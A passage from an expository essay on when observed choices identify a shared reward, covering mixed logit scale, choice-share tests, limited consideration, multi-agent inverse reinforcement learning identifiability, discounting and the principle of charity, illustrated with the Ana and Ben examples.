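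A good fit by the shared-reward model would still be some evidence for a shared reward. For 50 people and ten dishes, that model has 58 free parameters, while the shared-planner model has 450, nine reward gaps for each person. If the two models fitted about equally well, someone who explained the differences between people by taste would have to accept a remarkable coincidence, that everyone's reward gaps differed only in scale.

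In practice, two groups can easily pass the test without good evidence that they share tastes. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst fits separate models to the two groups, then a joint model with common weights and a different β for each group, and checks whether the joint model fits significantly worse. They applied it to a survey of 318 people about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife, after splitting off 68 who seemed to have answered at random. The test did not reject common tastes (p = 0.08). But the random group's estimated β was about 0.00000002 times that of the others, which is effectively zero, and with a β of zero any tastes fit equally well.

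Their simulated example is more worrying, because nobody in it chooses at random. One group of 5,000 cares about four features, with weights of 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. The other 5,000 do not care about the first two features and have weights of 1 and −1 on the rest. The tastes differ by construction, yet the test shows almost perfect agreement (p = 0.9995), which would lead a researcher to conclude that the second group is merely noisier.

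The procedure is more persuasive when there is another reason to expect the same tastes. Davis and colleagues also compared answers from the same 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations, who picked the most and the least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds. The two sets of answers passed the test, with a β for "least important" 0.37 times that for "most important". But the sample was small, and one reason for not monitoring scored 0.69 on the "most important" question and −0.16 on the "least important" question.

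### The dispute over scale

Choice modellers call β *scale*. Their standard model of differences between people is the *mixed logit*, which gives each person their own products βw and estimates how those products are distributed in the population. From 1999 on, Jordan Louviere and colleagues argued that some of the variation in taste estimated with these models is really variation in scale. Others went further and suggested that people's relative tastes may be much more alike than researchers had thought.

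*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and colleagues, 2010) turned the idea into a model that gives each person a set of taste weights and a separate random scale factor that multiplies them. The paper compares this model with two simpler ones on ten data sets. In one of the simpler models only scale varies, and the other is an ordinary mixed logit with normally distributed weights. On two criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model with varying scale beat the mixed logit on all ten data sets. Fiebig and colleagues concluded that some consumers choose very randomly, while others decide almost entirely on one feature.

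Hess and Rose argue that the comparison cannot show that scale varies, though they do not deny that it does. A scale factor makes all of a person's products of scale and taste larger or smaller together, and a mixed logit that lets these products be correlated already allows for this. The extra factor adds a different shape of distribution. Multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one, which is always positive and has a long right tail, gives a more flexible distribution than the normal alone, and this may be why the model fits better.

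They tested the objection on the Danish route choices. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so multiplying lognormal weights by a separate lognormal scale factor leaves their distribution lognormal. In the table, a log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Distribution of taste weights | Separate random scale | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | No | 2 | −11,378.70 |
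| Same for everyone | Yes | 3 | −10,257.30 |
| Normal, correlated | No | 5 | −9,653.97 |
| Normal, correlated | Yes | 6 | −9,347.30 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | No | 4 | −9,462.84 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | Yes | 5 | −9,326.45 |
| Lognormal, correlated | No | 5 | −9,326.70 |
| Lognormal, correlated | Yes | 6 | −9,323.86 |

When the weights are normally distributed, letting scale vary improves the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter, which earlier researchers would have taken as proof that scale varies. The improvement falls to less than 3 when the weights are correlated and lognormal, and Hess and Rose attribute such differences to simulation error in estimation. This seems decisive against inferring from a better fit that scale varies.

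The same table also contains evidence against a strict shared reward, though Hess and Rose do not use it for this. The model in the second row makes that assumption, with common weights and a lognormal β for each person. Letting the weights for time and cost vary separately, as in the seventh row, improves the log-likelihood by 931 with two more parameters. These travellers appear to differ in how they trade time against money, unless some error more complicated than noise distorts the trade-off. Insisting on common weights also changes a practical estimate, the value of an hour, which falls from about 38 kroner in the first row to less than 9 in the second.

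Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* why correlation between the products is hard to interpret. When people choose household appliances, those who respond strongly to a rebate may also respond strongly to cheap financing, because they like any saving. Those who dislike borrowing may want the rebate but not the financing. People with a high β will respond more strongly to both. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all these influences, and we can't tell from the choices how much each contributes. With ten features, there are 45 correlations to estimate. The usual version of the generalized model replaces them with one parameter, called scale, which captures as much of the correlation as one parameter can, whatever its source.

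They also define scale as how strongly a person responds to the features in the model, relative to everything the researcher left out. Ben may therefore have a low β because he is responding to something the observer has not recorded, rather than because he lacks skill.

Hess and Rose recommend tying scale to something measured separately, such as how engaged respondents are with the survey. This helps only if the measure is related to noise and not to taste, and respondents who skim the questions might do so because they care less about the subject. The same problem affects estimates of noise in choices between gambles, and models that give each rater of language model answers their own β.

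### What a population prior adds

An observer who cannot separate taste from noise in Ben's choices may still know something about how tastes and βs vary across the population, and can express this knowledge as a probability distribution, called a *prior*. Ana's log-odds of picking A over B are 5.4 times Ben's. Suppose that reward gaps and βs are both lognormal, independent of each other, and equally variable on a logarithmic scale. The best estimate then splits the factor of 5.4 evenly, so that Ana's reward gap between A and B and her β are each about 2.3 times Ben's. If the variance of reward gaps on the logarithmic scale is instead four times that of βs, the factors become 3.9 for the reward gap and 1.4 for β.

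The prior therefore gives an answer between its two extreme cases, the shared planner and the shared reward. But observing more lunches would not correct a mistaken prior, because it would only make the estimate of the factor of 5.4 more precise, without changing how that factor is split between taste and noise.

The observer can estimate the variances from the population, instead of assuming them, if people's tastes for different features are independent of each other and of β. Only β could then make all of a person's products rise and fall together, so the covariance between the logarithms of the products equals the variance of log β. The model in the sixth row of the table makes this assumption, and its estimates from the Danish data imply that scale accounts for 95% of the variance in the logarithm of people's sensitivity to time, and taste for 5%. The model in the seventh row has no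 separate scale and attributes all of the variance to correlated tastes. The two models' log-likelihoods differ by only 0.25, so the 95% comes from the independence assumption and not from the choices.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) explicitly assumes that taste and noise are independent. In its model, people reveal a preference by choosing and by stating a valuation, each with its own noise. If noise may depend on preference, a population can include both people with high values whose valuations are noisier than their choices and people with low values whose choices are noisier than their valuations. Assuming independence excludes such mixtures, and with them some combinations of average choices and average valuations, so data can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong.

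There are ordinary reasons to expect this assumption to be wrong. Someone who hardly cares which dish they get has little reason to think about the choice, so weak preferences and low βs may go together. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) makes a weaker assumption. It studies people who may overlook some available options, divides them into preference types, and lets the types differ in which options they tend to consider. Consideration has to be independent of the strength of taste only within each type. This is easier to believe, but it is still an assumption about what goes on in people's heads, and the estimates of taste depend on it.

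### Choice shares without names

An observer often knows only that 60% of a population picked A over B, not who made which choice. Each person might pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always pick A and the rest always B. In the second case, treating the population as a single noisy person can make sensible people look irrational.

Suppose three equally large groups always choose what they like best. One ranks the dishes A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of the population then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, although nobody has made an error. No single reward could produce this pattern under a planner that picks the better of two options more often than not.

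Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, asks when such patterns require something beyond differences in taste. The rival explanation is *comparison difficulty*, which means that some pairs of options are harder to compare than others, so people may choose almost at random between the options in a hard pair even when one is much better. If comparison difficulty does not vary, a single noisy person who prefers A to B and B to C must pick A over C at least as reliably as they pick A over B or B over C. A population with mixed tastes need not meet this condition, but the shares that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A must sum to between 1 and 2, because anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at least one of these statements and at most two. Si shows that this looser rule also holds when the individuals are noisy.

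If two thirds of people pick A over B, two thirds pick B over C, and two thirds pick C over A, the three shares sum to 2, the most that differences in taste alone can produce. Suppose instead that 90% pick A over B, 90% pick B over C, but only 60% pick A over C. The remaining 40% pick C over A, so the sum is 2.2. Differences in taste alone cannot produce this, but a single person who finds A and C hard to compare could.

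Si applied this reasoning to two existing experiments. In one, 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. In the other, people made 192,000 judgements about which of two distorted images looked more like an original. The table shows how often sets of five options broke the rules of each model.

| Data | One noisy person | One person with comparison difficulty | Mixed population without comparison difficulty |
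|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 99.0% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Images | 92.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Random shares | Over 99.9% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

The last row matters because a model that allowed every pattern of choices would fit any data. The mixed-population model rules out more random data than the comparison-difficulty model does, yet it fits the real data better. A separate task supports the mixed-population explanation for the snacks. Participants compared each snack with the same chocolate bar ten times. Nine of the 31 always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six always had the opposite order. Noise around a common ranking would be very unlikely to produce such consistent, opposite preferences.

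These results show that differences between people are enough to explain the patterns, but they don't rule out comparison difficulty. The differences also don't have to be in values. In the image experiment, people differ in perception, and the mathematics is the same.

An observer can also learn little from shares about whether individuals are noisy at all. Si proves that with up to six options, any shares that a mixed population of noisy people produces in choices between two options could also come from a mixed population of people who never waver, so an observer can always attribute all the variation to taste. With seven or more options, some patterns require noise. For example, people might be almost evenly divided over options close together in a ranking but almost unanimous about options far apart.

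### Fixing the ranking or observing the order

The opposite approach holds preferences fixed and attributes all the variation to cognition. Dardanoni and colleagues (2020) take this approach in a model that *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) describes and generalises. Everyone has the same known ranking, but people differ in how many options they can consider. For example, someone who can consider two options looks at a random pair and picks the better one.

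With three dishes ranked A, B, C, people who consider only one dish pick each a third of the time. People who consider two pick A two thirds of the time, B one third, and C never. People who consider all three always pick A. Suppose the canteen sells 70% A, 20% B and 10% C. Only people who consider a single dish pick C, so they must make up 30% of the population. They also account for half of the sales of B. People who consider two dishes account for the other half, so they must make up another 30%. The remaining 40% consider all three.

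If everyone shares the same reward, an observer can recover the whole distribution of cognitive ability from one menu, without knowing who chose what. Some sales figures would contradict this model. Sales of 45%, 45% and 10%, for example, would require a negative number of people who consider all three dishes. But the original sales of 70%, 20% and 10% fit equally well if everyone considers every dish and 70% like A best, 20% B and 10% C. The observer therefore needs a reason from outside the sales data to believe that everyone shares the ranking, such as A being the same product as B at a lower price.

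Kops and colleagues show when this strategy can recover the share of each type of person in a population if the observer knows only which options each type might choose. In general, it can do so if and only if every type can be paired with a different option that it might choose, which requires at least as many options as types. Knowing the shares does not settle whether the types differ in values or in skill.

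A model can let both tastes and attention vary if researchers have additional information about how people choose. In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2026) consider people who read down a list, such as search results, stop at some point, and take the best option they have seen. Those who stop before the first item take nothing. Suppose 80% of people continue at each step. When the list is a, then b, 20% take nothing and 19.2% take b. Of those who take something, 24% take b, which understates its popularity because some of them stopped before seeing it. Only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of people reach b. Dividing 19.2% by 64% gives 30%, the true share of people who prefer b.

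The observer can calculate the 64% without knowing anyone's tastes by comparing how often people take nothing when offered a and b with how often they take nothing when offered b alone. This requires menus that vary, and the chance of reading on must depend only on what remains on the list. How far people read must also be independent of what they like, which would not hold for someone who keeps reading because they dislike everything so far.

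*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) gives some reason to treat attention as separate from taste. It compares treatments that differ in how much effort it takes to consider the options. What people considered changed with the effort required, but the data did not reject the hypothesis that their preferences stayed the same. The estimates also pointed to two main preference types, so differences in attention did not explain all the differences in people's choices. The estimates rely on specific formulas for attention and attitudes to risk.

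Cattaneo and colleagues tried their method on a laboratory experiment in which 39 people chose between four ways to travel and later reported their own rankings. Among 20 people who had seen every possible menu, the method's estimate of the share who preferred one option to another differed from the reported share by 3.8 percentage points on average, and by 7.4 at most. This is encouraging, but the test was not severe, because people chose the default, which stands for taking nothing, in at most about 4% of tasks that offered any of the four options, so there was little inattention to correct. The estimates were also very uncertain, and for one pair the interval for the share ran from 11% to 100%.

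The same experiment shows that assuming a shared reward rules out few rankings when the model places almost no restrictions on attention. Cattaneo and colleagues assumed that everyone had the same ranking, and that adding options to a menu never makes people more likely to notice a given one. Using data from the 21 people who had seen every menu, they could not reject any of the 24 possible rankings of the four options. In a larger group of 37, who had reported nine different rankings between them, the stricter of two tests still could not reject 16 of the 24.

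## Using different environments and constraints to identify a shared reward

Assuming that people share a reward rules out many more possible rewards when the observer knows how each person plans and can compare people in different circumstances. The results that show this are about decisions with later consequences, where someone may accept an unpleasant step for what follows. They assume a particular form of planner, because observing people in new environments reveals nothing more about the reward if the planner is unrestricted.

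### What one person's choices leave open

Suppose that a person is always in one of several states, such as a place to live, and picks an action once a year. Their discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to next year's reward relative to this year's. The usual planner for such problems extends Boltzmann choice. In state s, the person picks action a with probability proportional to the exponential of

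(r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]) / λ,

where r(s,a) is the reward for taking a in s, V(s′) is the value of being in the next state s′, and E averages over the states that might come next. The noise level λ is 1/β.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this planner leaves the reward wide open. For any policy π that gives every action some chance, and for any function V at all, the reward

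r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

produces exactly that policy. A choice reveals the sum of what an action brings now and what it leads to later, but not how the sum divides. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers and a policy fixes only nk − n of them.

Ana rents a flat in one of two districts, East or West, and each year she stays or moves to the other. Her γ is 0.5 and her λ is 1. She stays in 94.2% of her years in East and 76.9% of her years in West. Let g be the value to her of being in East minus the value of being in West. The formula then gives three reward differences:

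- a year of staying in East is worth 0.203 + 0.5g more than a year of staying in West;
- leaving East costs 2.797 − 0.5g, compared with staying there that year;
- leaving West costs 1.203 + 0.5g.

Her choices are compatible with any g. If g is 1.59, East is better by 1 unit and moving in either direction lowers her reward by 2 units. If g is −1, West is better by about 0.3 units, and leaving East lowers her reward far more than leaving West. Both rewards predict the same choices every year.

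Economists knew about this problem before machine learning researchers did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to work by John Rust in 1994 and by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. If Ana made no errors, her choices would reveal even less, since they would show which action she likes best in each state but not by how much. A reward that is the same everywhere would also fit her choices, because it makes every action optimal.

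Some responses add an assumption about the person instead of new evidence. One is to pick a V. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect treat V as constant, which amounts to assuming that people ignore the future. Another is to prefer rewards with a simple structure, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

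### Adding a second person

Ben chooses between the same districts with the same reward and the same λ, but he is more patient, with a γ of 0.9.

| | Ana (γ = 0.5) | Ben (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays when in East | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Stays when in West | 76.9% | 46.0% |
| Log-odds of staying in East | 2.797 | 4.159 |
| Log-odds of staying in West | 1.203 | −0.159 |

An observer who assumed that Ana and Ben both ignore the future would conclude that Ana dislikes leaving West and that Ben is slightly glad to leave it. The observer would be mistaking a difference in patience for a difference in values.

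Cao and colleagues showed that observing a second person can identify the reward. Suppose that two people have the same reward but different discount factors, or face different probabilities of ending up in each state. By the formula, each person's policy is consistent with a family of rewards, one for each V, and a shared reward must belong to both families. If the differences between the two people are large enough in a precise sense, the families overlap in at most one reward, up to an added constant that changes neither policy.

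Their condition is hard to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated it. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of probabilities of going from each state to each other state in the two people's environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Write the blocks

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ  I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

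for all the actions underneath one another. The reward is fixed up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. There are 2n unknown values, n for each person, and the harmless constant accounts for the missing 1.

The condition is simpler if only the discount factors differ. Subtracting the matrix for each of the other actions from the matrix for one action, then stacking the differences, must give a matrix of rank n − 1. This means that the person's actions must make enough difference to where they end up. Staying and moving lead to different districts, so the rank is 1, exactly the rank required for two states.

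Cao and colleagues tried this in a simulation with ten states, five actions and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25. When their search used only one policy, it found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When it used both policies, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

### Solving the two-district example

Let h be the value to Ben of being in East minus the value of being in West. The formula gives the following expressions for the same three reward differences.

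| | From Ana's choices | From Ben's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of East | 0.203 + 0.5g | 0.760 + 0.1h |
| Cost of leaving East | 2.797 − 0.5g | 4.159 − 0.9h |
| Cost of leaving West | 1.203 + 0.5g | −0.159 + 0.9h |

If Ana and Ben share a reward, the two expressions in each row must be equal. Adding the rows for the advantage of East and the cost of leaving it eliminates g and gives 3.000 = 4.919 − 0.8h, so h is 2.40 and g is 1.59. East is therefore better by 1 unit and leaving it costs 2 units, which neither person's choices could establish alone.

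The row for leaving West has not been needed so far, and it may turn out to be false. Here it holds, since both expressions equal 2. Adding the two rows about leaving cancels g and h and leaves the condition being tested: the log-odds of staying in East and in West must have the same sum for both people, whatever the common reward is. The sum is 2.797 + 1.203 = 4.000 for Ana and 4.159 − 0.159 = 4.000 for Ben. Patience makes Ben more reluctant to leave East and more willing to leave West by equal amounts, so it does not change the sum.

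If Ben stayed in West in 60% of years, his log-odds there would be 0.405 and his sum 4.564. No common reward would then fit, so at least one of the assumptions about the shared reward, the planners or the environment would be wrong.

The observer can also lose the test if Ben's λ is unknown. This λ multiplies both of his log-odds, so the equation becomes λ × 4.564 = 4.000 and gives a λ of 0.876, or a β of 1.14. A common reward now fits Ben's 60% exactly, with East better by 0.57 units. Because the leftover equation is now used to estimate Ben's noise, it can't also test whether the reward is shared, as long as the λ it gives is positive.

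If Ana and Ben had equal discount factors, the observer would learn nothing about the reward from Ben. Because they share a planner and a reward, his policy would have to match Ana's. The observer could then conclude from the equations only that g equals h, and their common value could still be any number.

### What a leftover equation can miss

Passing the test is weak evidence for a shared reward. Suppose Ana actually finds the two districts equally pleasant, and moving costs her 2 units in either direction. She then stays in 88.1% of years wherever she lives, and her log-odds again sum to 4.000. Ben still prefers East by 1 unit. The equation holds although their values differ, because it depends only on the costs of moving, which they share. An observer who assumes a common reward will find one that fits both people's choices perfectly but is wrong about both of them. In that reward, East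 is better by 1.125 units, leaving East costs 0.875, and leaving West costs 3.125.

The equation does not test the discount factors either, because they do not appear in it. If the observer believes that Ben's γ is 0.7 when it is really 0.9, the original data still fit exactly, but the inferred advantage of East is 2.2 units instead of 1. A helper might then give up 1.5 units to get someone a year in East that is worth only 1.

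Sampling error weakens the test further. Ben rarely leaves East, so 100 observed decisions there would include only one or two moves. The standard error of his log-odds would be about 0.8, which is larger than the 0.56 discrepancy that counted against a common reward above.

Larger problems allow stricter tests. In the simulation by Cao and colleagues, ten states and five actions give 50 equations. If the rank condition holds, 19 of them are enough to determine the values, which leaves 31 as checks. Estimating one unknown noise level would use only one of these. If a common reward passed 31 separate checks in real data, the result would be hard to dismiss as an accident, unless the planners were flexible enough to make the checks pass anyway.

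### Which environments to observe

Some observers can choose the circumstances in which they watch people. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an experimenter who watches one agent in a series of environments. The agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on which state it reaches. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that an experiment could remove from ambiguity that would always remain. No experiment can determine the unit or the zero point of the reward.

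If the experimenter can build any environment, a short procedure removes everything else:

1. Offer the agent a choice between remaining in one state forever and remaining in another. A single environment can contain many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between remaining there and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds, again by halving, until the agent is close to indifferent. The odds then give that state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

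With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments, and the number grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The design also makes the discount factor irrelevant, because the agent stays permanently with whatever it chooses. But it depends heavily on the assumption that people choose optimally. If people exaggerate small probabilities, their choices between gambles would be misleading, and the procedure would attribute the exaggeration to their reward.

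Real experimenters have fewer options. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who can only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze, where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards was off by more than 5 on at least one square. An agent that always walks to the best square reveals little about the others, but walls that lengthen the route to that square can show how far the agent is willing to walk before it chooses a less valuable one.

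*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) extended this approach to noisy agents. The method first observes the agent in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In simulations, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward.

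No choice of environment helps identify rewards for features that people cannot influence. Rolland and colleagues proved that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of observed people is enough to identify the reward. If people get an extra reward on windy days whatever they do, it does not affect their behaviour. But that reward may matter a great deal when deciding whether people would be better off in a calmer place.

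Predicting behaviour is easier than identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid with wind, and after observing four of them under different winds they could predict optimal behaviour under a new wind, although the reward was still not identified. They also studied a model of a firm's investment, with productivity shocks that the firm cannot control. The rank of the matrix was 552, but identification required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, the firm's output, its capital and its investment, the data identified all three weights. As with taste weights, restricting the form of the reward identified it when more data could not.

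### Identified but poorly measured

The rank condition tests whether unlimited data would determine the reward. With limited data, two people in nearly the same circumstances provide nearly the same information. In the two-district calculation, a 10% error in the estimate of how often Ben stays in West changes the inferred advantage of East by about 0.1 units. If Ana's γ were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the same error would change it by about 0.9 units, almost as much as the advantage itself.

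In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) examine this problem for firms whose profits depend on a rival's actions. Three markets in which the rival enters with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy a rank condition, but the differences between them are far too small to use. In the simplest case, reducing the variation in the rival's behaviour to a tenth means that about a hundred times as much data is needed.

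They checked how much information real data contain, using American Airlines' entry decisions on 241 routes where Southwest was a possible rival. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observed quarters, so the data contain little evidence of how American behaves without it. Of the effects of Southwest that could in principle be identified from the data, even the most precisely estimated had a confidence interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour varied by only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take roughly 35 times as much information.

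Liu and Lin also assume that American has the same payoffs, discount factor and distribution of random influences in every market. They stress that pooling data from different markets is informative only because of this assumption. If American's payoffs differ between routes, each route is a separate problem with its own unknowns.

### When the planner or the constraints are wrong

All these theorems assume that the observer knows the form of the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which mistakes about the planner are harmless. When the data come from one person, assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. This is no longer true when data from several people are pooled, because a mistake about Ben's λ rescales his column of the table but not Ana's.

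Even for one person, a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead can produce an inferred reward under which different actions are best. For example, suppose that a bet wins or loses 10 units with equal probability. A person who cares only about the average treats it like a bet that pays nothing either way, so an observer cannot tell the two rewards apart from that person's choices. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the first bet is worth 8 units on average and the second is still worth nothing. An observer who has the probabilities wrong confuses rewards that differ in this way.

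The observer also has to know what each person was able to do. If Ben's lease prevents him from leaving East in half of the years, he leaves in about 3% of the years when he can, not 1.5%. His log-odds of staying by choice are then 3.45 instead of 4.16. An observer who doesn't know about the lease will attribute the difference to his reward or his patience. The same difficulty arises when employers offer their staff different insurance plans.

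Small errors about the policy can matter too. Skalse and Abate proved that for any planner that responds continuously to reward, including the Boltzmann planner, two policies can be almost identical even though their rewards rank outcomes in opposite ways. For example, someone who slightly prefers A to B may pick A 50.1% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.9% of the time. The theorem is about the worst case, and a helper who guessed the wrong preference here would do little harm, but applying the inferred reward where the stakes are higher could do more.

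Recent methods are meant to rely less on an exact planner. Villin and colleagues assume a known noise level in their main results, but they show that if the assumed level is wrong, the error grows only in proportion to how far the person falls short of the assumed ideal. Kim and colleagues bound how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour instead of modelling the shortfall. They argue against Boltzmann planners by constructing data on which a method with a separate β for each demonstrator stays wrong by a fixed amount, while the error of their own method can be made arbitrarily small. Their method can recover the right set of rewards even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough and the declared bounds are close to the true shortfalls.

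A shared reward is most plausible when both sets of observations come from the same person. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing someone whose environment changes over time. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) changes the person's attention instead. A robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations, then asks for new ones in which the person attends to features they had neglected. The model uses one reward for both sets but gives each set its own β for each feature, which is high for the features the robot asked about. Because the robot asked the person to change what they attend to, there is reason to think that the planner changed and the reward did not. Assuming that different people share a reward requires a separate argument, such as the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker's argument for treating tastes as shared.

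### Is impatience a value or a bias?

The theorems treat the discount factor as part of the planner. This is mathematically convenient, but it does not make Ana's impatience a mistake. Suppose she lives in West and a helper could move her to East permanently. The move would lose her 2 units of reward now and gain her 1 unit every year, starting next year. With her own γ of 0.5, the later gains are worth 1 unit in total, so she should stay. With Ben's γ of 0.9, they are worth 9, so she should go. The observer has identified the reward correctly in both cases, but the advice still depends on whether Ana's impatience is one of her values. If it is, Ana and Ben have different values even though they have the same r.

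There is some reason to treat at least part of human impatience as a bias. People change their minds merely because time has passed, which someone with a constant discount factor would never do. Many psychologists and economists think people are better described by *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the degree of impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym. Membership costs 1 unit, exercising in the next period costs 16, and the benefits in the period after that are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 unit at the start, so the person joins, planning to exercise. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

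Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to handle this conflict:

- A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan, so they join and exercise.
- A *naive* person does not foresee the change of mind, so they join and then go home.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees it and never joins.

All three have the same reward and the same discounting but act differently. So an observer must know both how much people discount the future and what they expect of their later selves. Someone who assumed everyone was resolute would conclude that the naive member disliked exercise more than the resolute one did.

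They also proved that behaviour in one environment is generally not enough to correct for such impatience. In almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, some other reward fits the person's behaviour equally well, but someone with a constant discount factor should act differently under it than under the true reward. This holds unless that discount factor matches the person's own discounting over the first step. Ana's choices show the same problem without hyperbolic discounting. They fit both a reward that makes East better by 1 unit and one that makes West better by 0.3. A patient Ana should leave West under the first reward and stay under the second.

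If Ben really shares Ana's reward, an observer can use his choices to decide between those two rewards. No comparable evidence can settle how to help the naive gym member, who judges exercising to be worth 1 unit before joining and −1 after. Both judgements follow from the same reward, so a helper who has identified the reward still does not know which judgement to act on.

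## Reasons to assume a common way of deciding

Observers often assume that everyone has the same planner because this keeps the calculations manageable. Some philosophers make a similar assumption because they think nobody can make sense of another person without supposing that the two of them are much alike. Psychological accounts of how people infer one another's goals seem to support this assumption too. There is also a moral argument for a shared planner, because the alternative is to tell people who behave unusually that they are making a mistake.

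### Interpreting a stranger

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what a speaker believes, wants and means. To infer someone's beliefs from what they say, an interpreter has to know what their words mean, but learning what the words mean requires some idea of what they believe. Davidson's solution is a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes a good deal of agreement with the speaker from the start.

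He applied the principle to values in a 1986 essay that appears in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004). He argues that interpreters have to rely on their own standards of consistency and view of what is true. They should expect a person's preferences to be consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They should also expect those preferences to agree broadly with their own. Davidson allows that preferences may differ more than beliefs do, and he finds disagreement about a particular act easier to understand than disagreement about general principles. But he thinks interpreting anyone correctly requires the presumption that similar causes lead people to similar evaluations. He regards this as a condition of interpretation, not a finding about human beings.

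Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, states more exactly what the two people have in common. Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, and want to know his beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis proposes six principles, of which two matter here:

- Charity: some common inductive method would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Some common system of basic values would lead from our beliefs to roughly our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to roughly his.
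- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of his actions has the highest expected utility of those open to him.

The inductive method and maximising expected utility belong to the planner, and the basic values are the reward. Lewis therefore presumes that people share both, so only differences in their evidence can explain why they act differently. If Ben mostly picks dish B, Lewis's interpreter would look for something in his past, such as falling ill after eating dish A, that would have led Ana to pick B too. If false beliefs count as part of the planner, this is a shared-reward explanation. If the researcher models beliefs separately, Ana and Ben share both a planner and a reward. Either way, charity gives no reason to prefer an explanation based on different values.

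Lewis expects the match to be only approximate, because training can change people's inductive methods and their basic values. Karl may or may not have learned to distrust hasty generalisations, which would affect his planner, or to like raw eel, which would affect his reward. When evidence cannot explain what Karl does, we cannot use the principle to decide whether to suspect his planner or his reward. Lewis accepts that if no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example.

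Richard Grandy's *principle of humanity* is closer to the shared-planner assumption. As Lander University summarises it, interpreters should assume that another person's beliefs are related to reality in much the same way as their own. People can then reach different conclusions, but they must form beliefs in similar ways. The shared-planner assumption also requires them to choose actions based on their values in the same way, which Grandy's principle, as summarised, does not cover.

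Charity is still useful, because Lewis's two principles together exclude the degenerate pairs. An observer who decides that Ben wants nothing, or that he values only doing whatever he does, gives him basic values very different from their own. An observer could keep values common by reversing the sign of everyone's, including their own, but then nobody would be acting for good reasons. Both principles are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Lewis admits that in using them we judge Karl by our own opinion of what he ought to want, and asks whether we would do better to use an opinion we don't hold.

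### One scheme for a whole kind

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis decided that he had been wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. He compares people to mass-produced calculators. In every working calculator, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. Lewis thinks we should say the same of a defective calculator in that state, even though the state has different effects there. Likewise, the right interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for his whole kind, even if it fits him badly.

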